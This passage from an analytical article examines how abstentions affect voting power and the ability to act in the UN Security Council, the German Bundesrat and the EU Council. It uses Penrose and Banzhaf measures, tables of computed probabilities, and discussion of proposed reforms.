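The Banzhaf index has the same problem. Felsenthal and Machover rescale the raw counts and obtain 0.104 for a permanent member and 0.048 for an elected one, which preserves the ratio of 2.2 to 1. Rescaling the Penrose measures instead gives 0.124 and 0.038. The two methods give the same result in the binary and fully ternary models, because all members in those models have the same number of options.

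| | Yes and no only | Mixed | Three options for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing profiles | 848 of 32,768 | 9,949 of 248,832 | 146,796 of 14,348,907 |
| Power to act | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Penrose measure, permanent member | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.023 |
| Penrose measure, elected member | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ratio of the Penrose measures | 10.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Blocking power, permanent member | 1 | 1 | 1 |
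| Blocking power, elected member | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The power to act is four times as high in the mixed model as in the fully ternary one, although both apply the practised rule. The difference arises because elected members vote yes half the time in the mixed model and a third of the time in the fully ternary one. A proposal needs nine yes votes, and the average number is 6.7 in the mixed model and 5 in the fully ternary one. The binary model has the highest average, 7.5, but its power to act is lower than in the mixed model because all five permanent members must vote yes.

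None of these percentages estimates how often real proposals pass, because governments negotiate a draft before they vote on it. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Felsenthal and Machover wrote their 2014 paper partly to correct two published figures for the Council's power to act, one by Coleman and one of their own.

### How the ratio depends on the abstention rate

The mixed model lets permanent and elected members vote yes at different rates. To see the effect of abstention alone, suppose that every member abstains with the same probability t and is otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no. The probability of a yes is then y = (1 − t)/2, and the probability of not voting no is q = (1 + t)/2. Let C(n, k) stand for the number of ways to choose k members out of n, and let j be the number of other permanent members who vote yes. For a permanent member, i is the number of elected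 members who vote yes. The Penrose measures are:

Permanent member: Σⱼ C(4, j) · yʲ · t⁴⁻ʲ · Σᵢ C(10, i) · yⁱ · q¹⁰⁻ⁱ, with j from 0 to 4 and i from 8 − j to 10

Elected member: y⁸ · Σⱼ C(5, j) · C(9, 8 − j) · t⁵⁻ʲ · q¹⁺ʲ, with j from 0 to 5

In both formulas, the permanent members who do not vote yes must all abstain, which is why powers of t appear. The first formula covers all cases with eight or more yes votes, while the second covers only those with exactly eight. When t is zero, the only terms left are those in which all the other permanent members vote yes, and the formulas give the binary results.

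| Abstention rate t | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0518 | 0.0051 | 10.1 | 2.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.0526 | 0.0065 | 8.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0515 | 0.0114 | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| 1/6 | 0.0458 | 0.0139 | 3.3 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0417 | 0.0143 | 2.9 | 2.1% |
| 1/3 | 0.0227 | 0.0111 | 2.0 | 1.0% |

The row for an abstention rate of 1/6 agrees with Gould and Rablen's *Equitable representation in councils* (2016), which derives this rate from a model of national ballots. The paper calculates a power of 0.0458 for a permanent member and 0.0139 for an elected one, a ratio of 3.3.

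Most of the fall in the ratio happens at low rates of abstention. Between t = 0 and t = 0.1, an elected member's measure more than doubles, while a permanent member's hardly changes. When all five permanent members vote yes, they supply five of the nine necessary votes, and the ten elected members usually supply more than the remaining four, so a single elected member's vote seldom decides the outcome. When some permanent members abstain, more elected members must vote yes for the resolution to pass, and a single elected member's vote is decisive more often.

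A permanent member's advantage over an elected member has two parts, and both are smaller when members often abstain. First, a permanent member needs only four other permanent members to refrain from vetoing, while an elected member needs five. This multiplies the ratio of their voting power by 1/q, where q is the probability that a permanent member does not vote no. Second, a permanent member is decisive with eight or more other yes votes, and an elected member only with exactly eight. When nobody abstains, the first part multiplies the ratio by 2 and the second by 5.0. When yes, no and abstention are equally likely, the factors are 1.5 and 1.4. The second factor falls so far because yes votes are scarcer, so when there are at least eight others, there are usually exactly eight.

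The abstention rate also affects how much of the fall is due to the practised rule. At a rate of 0.1, the ratio is 7.7 to 1 under the literal rule and 4.5 to 1 under the practised rule, so the treatment of abstentions accounts for more of the fall than the scarcity of yes votes does. With equal thirds, the two account for nearly equal shares in proportional terms.

The row for 0.02 uses the actual abstention rate, which Gould and Rablen take from a 1996 study by O'Neill. At this rate, a permanent member is 8.1 times as powerful as an elected one, which is much closer to the binary result than to the familiar ratio of two to one. Whether an a priori measurement should use an observed rate at all is disputed, but the two-to-one ratio holds only if members abstain about a third of the time.

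### Why the veto stays complete

A permanent member can stop every proposal under both rules, so a ratio of two to one does not mean that the veto is worth little. The member's blocking power, the probability that it could have stopped a proposal given that the proposal passed, is exactly 1 in every model, which, as Felsenthal and Machover remark, is what having a veto means.

An elected member could have blocked an adopted proposal only if it voted yes and the proposal received exactly nine yes votes. Its blocking power is 84/848 (about 0.10) in the binary model, 3,003/9,949 (0.30) in the mixed model, and 53,154/146,796 (0.36) in the fully ternary model. Abstention increases this power because a larger share of adopted proposals receive exactly nine yes votes, and it does not weaken the veto.

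A permanent member's Penrose measure can be small despite its veto, because many proposals would have failed anyway. Since a proposal always fails when the member votes no, the member's choice matters only if the proposal would pass with its yes vote. The Penrose measure is therefore the probability that a proposal passes when the member votes yes, which is only 2.3 percent in the fully ternary model.

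A member can have the strongest possible right to block even if its Penrose measure is low or equal to every other member's. For example, if a council of fifteen decides by unanimity in a binary game, every member has a veto and a blocking power of 1. Yet each member's Penrose measure is only 1/16,384, because the other fourteen almost never all vote yes, and the ratio between any two members' measures is one to one.

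### Getting proposals passed and getting them stopped

Freixas and Lucchetti argue that a single number does not adequately describe a member's power in a ternary game, because it does not show in which way the member is decisive. They compare it to a blood test that reports total cholesterol but not its two main components. Their index splits the Penrose measure into two components. The first is the probability that a proposal passes if the member votes yes but fails if the member abstains. The second is the probability that a proposal passes if the member abstains but fails if the member votes no.

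For an elected member, the first component is 53,154/3¹⁴, or 0.0111, and the second is zero. For a permanent member, the first is 69,876/3¹⁴, or 0.0146, and the second is 38,460/3¹⁴, or 0.0080. Permanent members therefore have more power even in getting proposals passed, about 1.3 times as much as elected members.

Turning an abstention into a yes is more likely to change the outcome for a permanent member than for an elected one, even though a yes has a weight of one for all fifteen members. The switch only helps if nobody vetoes the proposal. An elected member's yes can be the missing ninth vote only if none of the five permanent members votes no, while a permanent member's yes requires this only of the other four. If each member votes yes, abstains or votes no with probability 1/3, each permanent member avoids a veto with probability 2/3, so the no-veto condition is 3/2 times as likely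 to hold for a permanent member.

The final figure is somewhat lower than 3/2 because a permanent member's fourteen colleagues include one fewer permanent member and one more elected member than an elected member's colleagues do. A permanent member who does not vote no is equally likely to vote yes or abstain, while an elected member votes yes only one time in three. A permanent member's colleagues are therefore a little less likely to cast exactly eight yes votes. In the mixed model, elected members also vote yes half the time, and the advantage is exactly 3/2.

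When voting yes, voting no and abstaining are equally likely, nearly two thirds of a permanent member's measured power comes from getting proposals passed and only about a third from the veto. This split depends on the abstention rate. When the abstention rate t is 0.1, the veto component is the larger one, at 0.031 compared with 0.020 for getting proposals passed. The permanent member's advantage over an elected member in getting proposals passed also rises, to about 1.8 to 1.

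Freixas and Lucchetti also prove that each component is the only measure that satisfies a certain set of three conditions, or axioms. The axioms for the first component are as follows:

- Suppose that one new rule passes a proposal if either of two old rules would pass it, and another new rule passes it only if both would. A member's power under the two new rules must add up to its power under the two old ones.
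- A member's power is zero if changing its yes to an abstention never matters, and one if this change always decides the outcome.
- The third axiom concerns rules with just one minimal way to pass a proposal, in which certain members must vote yes, certain others must at least abstain, and the rest are irrelevant. If a member whose yes is necessary forms a bloc with another such member, its power triples. If it forms a bloc with a member who must at least abstain, its power grows by half. If the partner is irrelevant, its power stays the same.

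The axioms for the second component are analogous. The third axiom in each set assumes that yes, no and abstention are equally likely. A necessary yes has probability 1/3, so a bloc that makes it certain triples the member's power. At an abstention rate of t, the factors would be 2/(1 − t) and 2/(1 + t) instead of 3 and 3/2. The proof thus supports splitting the measure into two components but gives no independent reason for an abstention rate of one third.

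### What the ternary analysis implies for reform

Reformers of the Security Council complain that the permanent members have too much power and that the Council too often fails to act. Comparing voting power among sitting members captures only part of the first complaint, because permanent members always have a seat, while other countries serve two-year terms. Gould and Rablen (2016) therefore ask whether citizens of different countries have the same expected influence on the Council's decisions before anyone knows which countries will serve.

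In their model, citizens vote yes, abstain or vote no in a national ballot, each with probability 1/3. The government receives a mandate to vote yes if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a third of the electorate. The condition for a mandate to vote no is analogous, and without a mandate the government abstains. In large electorates, each mandate has a probability of 5/12, so the government abstains with probability 1/6. Gould and Rablen then simulate 100,000 years of elections to the Council to estimate how often each country would serve.

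They find that the United Kingdom's expected voting power exceeds its equitable level by about 21 times that level, and China's by almost four times. Among the regions, Africa has just over a quarter of its equitable power and Eastern Europe slightly more than double. The veto is compatible with this idea of equity. The permanent members could keep it and still meet the conditions if China served in about 24 of every 100 years, the United States in 12, and the United Kingdom and France in about six each.

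Gould and Rablen (2017), in *Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, apply the same approach to eleven reform proposals. They isolate eight changes to the Council's structure and judge each by its effect on equity and on the power to act, keeping the number of members at fifteen. Requiring two permanent members to vote no before a veto takes effect is the only change that improves both.

Five of the changes affect only who gets a seat. They include permanent seats without a veto, longer terms and immediate re-election. These don't change the power to act, but they make the Council less equitable, partly because they favour countries that already serve often. Redrawing the regional groups doesn't change the power to act either, but it improves equity. Replacing six elected members with new permanent members who have a veto makes the Council less equitable and reduces the power to act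 to 0.2 percent.

Adding members makes the Council more equitable but less able to act, and each further seat brings a smaller gain in equity. Gould and Rablen find that under the two-vote veto, the Council could add up to thirteen members and still be both more equitable and better able to act than it is now.

Some of their figures for the power to act do not fit the abstention rate they state. They report that the two-vote veto would raise the power to act from 1 percent to 2.21 percent, but 1 percent is the result for equal thirds, where yes, no and abstention are equally likely. With an abstention rate of 1/6, the two-vote veto raises the power to act from 2.3 percent under the present rule to 7.3 percent. With equal thirds, the increase is from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. The power to act more than doubles in both cases, so the reform's ranking still holds, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

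A binary model would exaggerate this gain. If every member votes yes or no with equal probability, allowing one permanent member to be outvoted raises the power to act from 2.6 to 12.3 percent, nearly a factor of five. The factor is 3.2 with an abstention rate of 1/6, and 2.3 when yes, no and abstention are equally likely. The more often permanent members abstain rather than vote no, the less the Council gains from a weaker veto. Gould and Rablen report that their qualitative results also hold at abstention rates below 1/6.

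Gould and Rablen also suggest a more modest reform based on the weights of the ternary game, which is to lower the quota from nine to eight. A permanent member's no would then no longer defeat a proposal that all fourteen other members support, since fourteen minus six is eight. They describe this as a minimal reduction of the veto, but the lower quota would also pass every proposal with eight yes votes and no veto. In the fully ternary model, it would add 201,785 passing profiles to the present 146,796, and only five of the new ones would override a permanent member. Keeping the quota at nine and changing the weight of a permanent member's no from −6 to −5 would add just those five.

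Any of these reforms would need the consent of the permanent members, and Gould and Rablen see no sign that any of those members is willing to give up its veto.

### A recent analysis without abstention

Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, proposes a single measure of concentration because existing power indices disagree about the Council. They put the ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's at about 100 to 1, 10 to 1 or 2.5 to 1, so the Council's critics can pick the index that makes power look most concentrated and its defenders the one that makes it look least concentrated. But Abe models the rule as if all five permanent members had to vote yes, so his result applies to the Charter's text rather than to the Council's practice.

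The Deegan-Packel index gives the lowest ratio. It counts only groups of yes voters that are just large enough to pass a proposal, gives each such group equal probability, and divides one unit of power equally among its members. Under the literal rule, each group consists of the five permanent members and four elected ones. A permanent member belongs to every group and receives 1/9 of the power, while an elected member belongs to four in ten groups and receives 2/45. Abe measures concentration by summing the squares of all fifteen Deegan-Packel shares, which gives about 0.081, compared with 0.067 for fifteen equal members.

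Abe compares this with the expansion that Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed in 2005, which he models as a council with eleven permanent and fourteen elected members. Because the proposal did not specify how many yes votes would be needed from each group, he tries every combination. All of them give a lower concentration than the present rule. If five permanent and four elected members must vote yes, the concentration is 0.042, about half its present value.

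This apparent improvement is hard to interpret. If five yes votes from eleven permanent members are enough, no single permanent member can block a proposal, so the calculation both enlarges the Council and removes the existing vetoes. Gould and Rablen describe the six new permanent seats as seats without a veto, whereas Abe puts all eleven permanent members in one class. Abe notes that his measure does not reflect how easily proposals pass. It gives the same value to a nine-member body that needs unanimity and to one that needs five votes.

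Listing the smallest groups of yes voters is also not enough to apply the measure to the rule the Council uses in practice. Any nine of the fifteen members can form such a group if the remaining permanent members abstain. All fifteen members would then receive equal shares, and the concentration would be 0.067, as if nobody had a veto. To reflect the veto, the measure would also have to take account of the members who must not vote no.

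## The German Bundesrat, where an abstention works as a no

Germany's sixteen state governments take part in federal legislation through the Bundesrat. They abstain often enough that their coalition agreements regulate when to do so, but the voting rule treats an abstention as a no. This applies to every state, whereas in the Security Council it applies only to the elected members. German politicians have repeatedly proposed changing the rule.

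### Sixteen blocks of votes

The states have 69 votes in total. Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg, Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia have six each, Hesse has five, seven middle-sized states have four each, and Bremen, Hamburg, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Saarland have three each. Votes vary much less than population. According to *Institutionelle Änderungen des Bundesrates* (Thiele 2010), North Rhine-Westphalia had 18.08 million inhabitants and Bremen 0.66 million, a ratio of 27 to 1, but North Rhine-Westphalia has only twice as many votes.

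Most decisions need an absolute majority of all the votes (35), and constitutional amendments need two thirds (46). The Bundesrat's *Plenary Session Voting* explains that the president usually counts only the yes votes, because only they determine whether either threshold is reached.

Each state must cast its votes as a block. If its representatives contradict each other, the state's vote is invalid, as the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2002 after two Brandenburg ministers voted differently on an immigration law. n-tv's *Uneins im Bundesrat* (July 2026) reported a similar split in Bremen, whose head of government praised a new law while his deputy blocked it, so Bremen's vote did not count. An invalid vote adds nothing to the yes total, so, like an abstention, it has the effect of a no.

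Many German states are governed by coalitions of parties that are on opposite sides in the federal parliament, the Bundestag. Their coalition agreements commonly provide that the state abstains if the partners can't agree. Birkmeier and colleagues describe this as a way for the partners to avoid a fight that started at the federal level and that they do not control. The rule also lets any partner, however small, prevent the state from voting yes.

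An abstention works against the motion being voted on, which can hurt or help the bill. If a bill needs the Bundesrat's consent, an abstention hurts it. For other bills, the Bundesrat can only ask for a mediation committee and afterwards lodge an objection, and each step needs 35 yes votes. The Bundestag can override an objection with an absolute majority, but needs a two-thirds majority if two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes supported the objection. Bavaria's *Abstimmungsverhalten 1041. Sitzung* (2024), the state's own voting record, lists an abstention "gemäß Koalitionsvertrag" (under the coalition agreement) on a bill about the use of health data. That bill did not need the Bundesrat's consent, so Bavaria's abstention helped it by making it harder to call the committee.

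### The vote on borrowing in March 2025

On 21 March 2025 the Bundesrat voted on a constitutional amendment that relaxed Germany's limit on government borrowing and allowed a special fund of 500 billion euros. Rahn (2025), in *Germany*, reported 53 of 69 votes in favour, with 46 needed. According to Clean Energy Wire, Brandenburg, Saxony-Anhalt, Thuringia and Rhineland-Palatinate abstained. Each of these states has four votes, which accounts for the 16 votes not cast in favour. The official record, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)* (2025), confirms that the chamber consented.

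The amendment had seven more votes than it needed, so no single state was decisive. Bavaria's support was the least certain. The Wire reported concerns that the Free Voters, the junior partner in the state's government, would block its vote. Without Bavaria's six votes the amendment would still have passed with 47. But it would have failed if Bavaria and any one other supporting state had abstained, even with no state voting against it.

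### The Augsburg model

*Abstentions in the German Bundesrat and Ternary Decision Rules*, a 2010 preprint by the University of Augsburg mathematicians Käufl, Pukelsheim and Ruff, examines what would happen if the Bundesrat gave abstentions an effect different from a no vote. The journal version, by Birkmeier and colleagues, uses the same model and reaches the same conclusions.

As in the Security Council calculation, every member abstains with the same probability t and votes yes with probability y = (1 − t)/2, independently of the others. The study varies t from zero to one third, which it describes as close to the highest rate likely in practice. It compares the present rule, which requires a share of all 69 votes, with a hypothetical rule that requires the same share of the votes cast, excluding abstentions.

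The study presents its results as curves, but exact values follow from its assumptions. Under the present rule it is enough to know which states vote yes. Six states have at most 33 votes and ten have at least 36, so a majority requires at least seven states, and any ten suffice. Of the 11,440 groups of seven states, 314 have 35 votes or more. Of the 12,870 groups of eight, exactly half do, because 69 is odd and either the group or the eight states outside it must have the majority. Of the 11,440 groups of nine, all but 314 do. With C(16, k) for the number of groups of k states, the power to act is:

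314 · y⁷(1 − y)⁹ + 6,435 · y⁸(1 − y)⁸ + 11,126 · y⁹(1 − y)⁷ + Σₖ C(16, k) · yᵏ(1 − y)¹⁶⁻ᵏ, with k from 10 to 16

A two-thirds majority requires at least ten states, because any nine together have at most 45 votes. The groups that can reach it are 1,124 groups of ten, 3,588 groups of eleven, every group of twelve except the one without any of the four largest states, and every group of thirteen or more.

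The calculation for the rule based on votes cast must also include the no votes. A simple majority then means more yes than no votes, and by symmetry the power to act is half the probability that there is no tie. The table gives the power to act under all four rules. Exactly two thirds is sufficient, as in the Bundesrat.

| Abstention rate t | Majority of all votes | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of all votes | Two thirds of votes cast |
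|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 21.6% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| 1/3 | 9.1% | 48.7% | 0.5% | 15.8% |

The present rule is very sensitive to abstention. Even at an abstention rate of 0.1, the power to act falls to 34.8 percent for ordinary decisions and 5.3 percent for constitutional amendments. The quota stays fixed while the average number of yes votes falls, from 34.5 when no state abstains to 23 when a third of them abstain.

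If only votes cast count, abstention hardly affects ordinary decisions. The small loss comes from ties, which are impossible when all 69 votes are cast and have a probability of 2.7 percent at t = 1/3. A two-thirds majority even becomes easier to reach, because lopsided results are more likely by chance when fewer states vote. If only one state votes, for example, the result is always unanimous.

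### What each state gains or loses

The next table shows the states' Penrose measures. The first number in each cell is for a state with six votes, the second for a state with three.

| Abstention rate t | Majority of all votes | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of all votes | Two thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.274 / 0.133 | 0.274 / 0.133 | 0.125 / 0.064 | 0.125 / 0.064 |
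| 0.2 | 0.208 / 0.100 | 0.306 / 0.149 | 0.036 / 0.019 | 0.158 / 0.081 |
| 1/3 | 0.124 / 0.059 | 0.334 / 0.163 | 0.011 / 0.006 | 0.193 / 0.099 |

Under the present rule, every state's chance of being decisive falls as abstention becomes more common, whereas it would rise if only votes cast counted. At t = 1/3, counting only votes cast would make a six-vote state 2.7 times as likely to be decisive on an ordinary motion and almost 18 times as likely on a constitutional amendment.

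When a motion needs more yes than no votes, a state with six votes is decisive if the other states' yes votes minus their no votes lie between −5 and +6. The rise under this second rule occurs because this difference tends to be closer to zero when more of the others abstain, so it falls in that range more often.

Birkmeier and colleagues extend the link between power and success to any abstention rate t. A state with Penrose measure β votes yes or no and gets its way with probability (1 − t)(1 + β)/2, and votes but loses with probability (1 − t)(1 − β)/2. At t = 1/3, Bavaria would get its way on ordinary motions 37 percent of the time under the present rule and 44 percent if only yes and no votes counted. It would vote and lose 29 percent of the time under the present rule and 22 percent under the alternative. Under either rule, it would abstain the remaining third of the time.

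Relative power, however, barely changes when states can abstain. When nobody abstains, the Banzhaf index for ordinary decisions is 8.8 percent for a state with six votes, 7.5 percent for Hesse, 5.7 percent for a state with four votes and 4.3 percent for one with three. These values are close to the states' shares of the votes. Under the present rule at t = 1/3, the largest states have 8.9 percent and the smallest 4.2 percent. Birkmeier and colleagues likewise find that the shares stay practically constant, and that no state gains or loses relative to another if the chamber changes the rule.

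This differs from the Security Council, where the treatment of abstentions changes the ratio of voting power between permanent and elected members. The states of the Bundesrat differ only in weight. An abstention works as a no for every state, and the model gives every state the same abstention rate, so neither the rule nor the rate gives any state an advantage over another. If large states abstained at a higher or lower rate than small ones, relative power could shift.

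The common rate is the weakest part of the model, and Birkmeier and colleagues call it "a bold hypothesis". They confirmed from the minutes that states vote yes or no more often than they abstain, but they could not get enough data from the archives to estimate separate rates. Coalition clauses suggest that the rates differ, since a state is more likely to abstain if its government mixes parties from both federal camps. They also suggest that abstentions cluster on the bills that divide those camps, whereas the model treats abstentions as independent. Eleven states now publish their voting decisions online, so researchers could test both points.

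### Requiring a share or a margin

A rule that ignores abstentions can require either a share of the votes cast or a margin of yes over no. The two are equivalent for a simple majority, since more than half of the votes cast means more yes than no, but they differ for a two-thirds majority. When all 69 votes are cast, a two-thirds majority needs at least 46 yes votes against 23 no votes. This requirement can be stated as 46 yes votes, a lead of 23, or twice as many yes as no votes, but these become three different rules once states abstain.

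Written as weighted ternary games, they differ in how heavily a no counts and in the total required:

| Rule | Each yes vote | Each no vote | Total required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all votes | +1 | 0 | 46 |
| Margin of 23 | +1 | −1 | 23 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | +1 | −2 | 0, with at least one yes |

The rules get more lenient from top to bottom. With 46 yes votes, there can be at most 23 no votes, so the margin is at least 23. With a margin of at least 23, there can be at most 23 no votes, so the yes votes are at least double the no votes. Neither implication holds in reverse. A motion with 40 votes for, 10 against and 19 abstaining misses the first quota but meets the other two. A motion with 20 for, 8 against and 41 abstaining passes only under the rule for votes cast.

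When nobody abstains, the power to act is 11.0 percent under all three rules. At t = 1/3, it is 0.5 percent under the first rule, 6.1 percent under the second and 15.8 percent under the third. Abstention therefore makes a constitutional amendment harder to pass under a margin rule and easier under a share rule, although neither rule counts the abstaining votes. Birkmeier and colleagues chose shares because the proposals debated in Germany concerned a proportion of the votes cast.

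### The proposal to count only yes and no

Wolfgang Schäuble, the best-known advocate of the change, proposed it as interior minister during the 2005–2009 legislative period. He wanted to overcome the stalemates that resulted as state coalitions increasingly differed from the federal one and abstentions became more frequent. A commission of the Bertelsmann Foundation had recommended a similar change in 2000. Schäuble, by then finance minister, raised the idea again in 2016 during negotiations over the states' finances, according to Vatter, Freiburghaus and Triaca's *Deutsches Bundesrats- vs. Schweizer Senatsmodell im Lichte sich wandelnder Parteiensysteme* (2017).

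Birkmeier and colleagues describe Schäuble's plan as an amendment to the Bundesrat's rules of procedure. Changing those rules would not be enough, because the constitution requires a majority of the chamber's votes. Thiele, who supports the change, says it needs a constitutional amendment. The plan would therefore need 46 yes votes in the Bundesrat, and abstentions would still count as no votes.

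One argument for the reform is that the current count misrepresents a state that abstains because its government cannot agree. The state has not rejected the bill, but its abstention counts as a no. Another argument is historical. Thiele points out that earlier German constitutions, from the Frankfurt constitution to Weimar's, generally let a simple majority decide in the chamber of states, and that the Bundesrat itself accepted motions with a simple majority until October 1950. The Augsburg figures support the practical argument that the chamber would pass more motions if it ignored abstentions.

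Critics on the federal reform commission of the Bundestag and Bundesrat objected that a minority of the states could then sustain a veto, that coalition governments could abstain for tactical reasons without visibly taking responsibility, and that states outside the two federal camps might lose influence. Thiele answers that the absolute majority rule does not prevent these problems either. Thiele is clearly right on the first point, since a motion with 34 votes for, 3 against and 32 abstentions fails today.

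Her answer to the worry that a minority could pass laws is less convincing. She relies on the quorum, which requires states with a majority of the votes to be present. But a state that attends and abstains counts as present, so Bremen's three votes could carry a motion if every other state abstained. That is improbable, but motions passing with fewer than 35 yes votes would not be rare. At t = 1/3, about 81 percent of the vote profiles that pass under a majority of votes cast have fewer than 35 yes votes. At t = 0.2, such profiles account for 56 percent of the probability of passing.

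Under the share rule, constitutional amendments would become easier to pass as more states abstained. Birkmeier and colleagues doubt that this is a reasonable political goal. They suggest keeping the present count for the two-thirds majority and ignoring abstentions only in ordinary decisions.

Even for ordinary decisions, the effect of the voting reform depends on which motions it covers. Vatter and colleagues put the share of bills that need the Bundesrat's consent at about 40 percent after the federal reform of 2006. On other bills, the Bundesrat votes on whether to call the mediation committee or to object. If the new count applied to these motions too, the chance of an objection in the model would rise from 21.6 to 48.9 percent at t = 0.2. The voting reform would then remove one obstacle to legislation but strengthen another, though the Bundestag could still override the objection. Limiting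 the new count to bills that need consent would avoid the increase in objections.

The model also assumes that t stays the same when the rule changes, which is doubtful here. Today, a small coalition partner that opposes a consent bill is satisfied with an abstention, because it keeps the state's votes from the yes side. If abstentions were left out of the count, the small partner would have a reason to insist on a no, and its larger partner would have less reason to accept a deal that could no longer stop the bill. Some abstentions would turn into yes or no votes, and some coalitions would find it harder to agree. The power to act of 48.9 percent is therefore not a prediction for a reformed Bundesrat, even if the states now abstain a fifth of the time.

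Two other proposals keep the majority rule but try to stop states from abstaining. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats agreed in 1996 to draw lots when they disagreed. The winner decided how the state would vote on the first disputed item, and the partners then took turns. The arrangement attracted ridicule at first, but Thiele considers it constitutional and notes that it encouraged the partners to keep negotiating. A later proposal would have forbidden abstention on bills that need the Bundesrat's consent, on the grounds that governments, unlike individual members of parliament, owe voters a decision. It lapsed when the reform talks of that period failed.

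Either measure would bring t to zero if every state adopted it. In the model, this raises the power to act on ordinary motions to 50 percent, slightly more than counting only the votes cast would, and keeps the requirement of 35 yes votes. Thiele still prefers changing the majority rule, because a ban would take away one of the ways a state can use its vote.

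## The EU Council, where the effect of an abstention depends on the majority required

In the Bundesrat, an abstention works as a no on every motion. In the Council of the European Union, where one minister from each of the 27 member states votes, an abstention works as a no when the treaties require a qualified majority and as a yes when they require unanimity.

### The rules in the treaties

The Council adopts about 80 percent of EU legislation by qualified majority. Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) requires yes votes from at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. Only yes votes count toward these thresholds, so an abstention counts as a vote against (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*).

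Under a further clause, at least four states are needed to block a proposal. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 percent of the population, so the other 24 states cannot reach the required 65 percent. If all 24 vote yes, the proposal passes anyway, because it has only three opponents. If Malta, the smallest state, abstains instead, it counts as the fourth opponent and the proposal fails.

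Unanimity applies to matters that governments consider sensitive. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists foreign policy, the admission of new members, indirect taxes and the EU's finances among them. Under Article 238 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), abstentions by members "present in person or represented" do not block decisions that require unanimity.

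| Majority required | What 27 states must do | An abstention works as |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 14 vote yes | a no |
| Qualified majority | 15 vote yes, with 65% of the population | a no |
| Qualified majority without a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief | 20 vote yes, with 65% of the population | a no |
| Unanimity | nobody votes no | a yes |

Some proposals would pass under unanimity but fail under qualified majority. If 14 states vote yes and 13 abstain, the proposal meets the unanimity requirement but is one yes short of a qualified majority. A proposal with 26 yes votes and a no from Malta would pass under qualified majority but fail under unanimity.

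Each rule leaves a government with two effective options, so a binary game can represent either rule if it counts an abstention as the vote, yes or no, that has the same effect. The one possible exception is a unanimity vote in which every government abstains, since it would be odd to adopt a proposal without a single yes.

Birkmeier and colleagues call the Council's practice unusual but mention a precedent for counting abstentions as support. In 1802, more Swiss voters rejected a new constitution than accepted it. The notables who had drawn it up counted the abstentions as yes votes, and the constitution took effect.

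Non-participation has a third effect. When some states do not take part in a policy, such as the euro, the Council calculates both percentages from the participating states alone. If six states do not participate, 12 of the remaining 21 are enough to meet the 55 percent condition. If the same six participated and abstained, the proposal would need 15 yes votes. A government can abstain whenever it likes, but non-participation usually depends on an opt-out from a whole policy area.

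### Constructive abstention in foreign policy

Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a government that abstains on a foreign policy decision can add a formal declaration that exempts it from applying the decision. It must still accept that the decision commits the Union, and it must not obstruct the resulting action. Cyprus used this procedure, known as constructive abstention, in 2008 to let the EU send a mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognise.

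The Council cannot adopt a decision if the states abstaining constructively make up at least a third of its members and have at least a third of the population. A third of the 27 members is nine states. The eight largest states have about three quarters of the population, but they could not block a decision by abstaining constructively because they are one state short. The nine smallest could not block one either, because they have less than 5 percent of the population.

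A constructive abstention therefore usually works as a yes, but it works as a no when it brings the number of constructive abstentions up to the limit. Governments then have four ordered options: yes, plain abstention, constructive abstention and no. Unlike with a plain abstention, always replacing a constructive abstention with a yes, or always with a no, would sometimes change the outcome.

In September 2026 eleven governments, including those of France and Germany, called for greater use of constructive abstention in place of vetoes. They also want to explore moving foreign policy decisions to qualified majority, as EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) reports. Article 31 allows this for decisions without military or defence implications, but the European Council of heads of state or government must agree unanimously. Georgi Gotev, who wrote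 the article, objects that constructive abstention cannot replace a government's right to refuse a policy it considers contrary to a vital interest.

The first proposal relies on abstaining governments to let decisions through, while the second, a move to qualified majority, would make each abstention count against the decision. Under qualified majority, a reluctant government willing to let a decision pass could no longer do so by abstaining, though it would also lose the power to block the decision alone.

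### Unanimity when 27 states vote at random

Under unanimity, a proposal passes if none of the 27 states votes against it. If each state votes yes or no with equal probability, the chance of this is (1/2)²⁷, about 7 in a billion. If each votes yes, abstains or votes no with probability 1/3, the chance is (2/3)²⁷, about 18 in a million, or some 2,400 times as high.

The increase depends entirely on how the rule treats abstentions. If the states chose among the three options in the same way but an abstention blocked the decision, all 27 would have to vote yes, and the chance would be (1/3)²⁷, or one in 7.6 trillion. A rule under which abstentions don't block a decision makes it 2²⁷, or about 134 million, times as likely for states that vote this way.

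If each member abstains with probability t and is otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, the power to act under unanimity is ((1 + t)/2)²⁷. This is about one in ten million when t is 0.1 and 18 in a million when t is 1/3. If all abstentions were constructive, the one-third limit would also defeat most of the proposals that no member voted against in the second case, and with present populations the power to act would fall to about 3 in a million.

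Under unanimity, a state is decisive when none of the other 26 votes no. Its Penrose measure is about 15 in a billion in the binary game and 26 in a million when yes, no and abstention are equally likely. Its blocking power is 1 in both games, as it is for any voter with a veto.

Real Council votes are often unanimous despite these low chances. *A year of Council votes* (von Ondarza, 2026) reviewed the Council's 97 public votes from July 2025 to July 2026 and found that all states voted yes in 52. Another 19 had abstentions but no votes against, so nobody voted no in 71 votes, or 73 percent.

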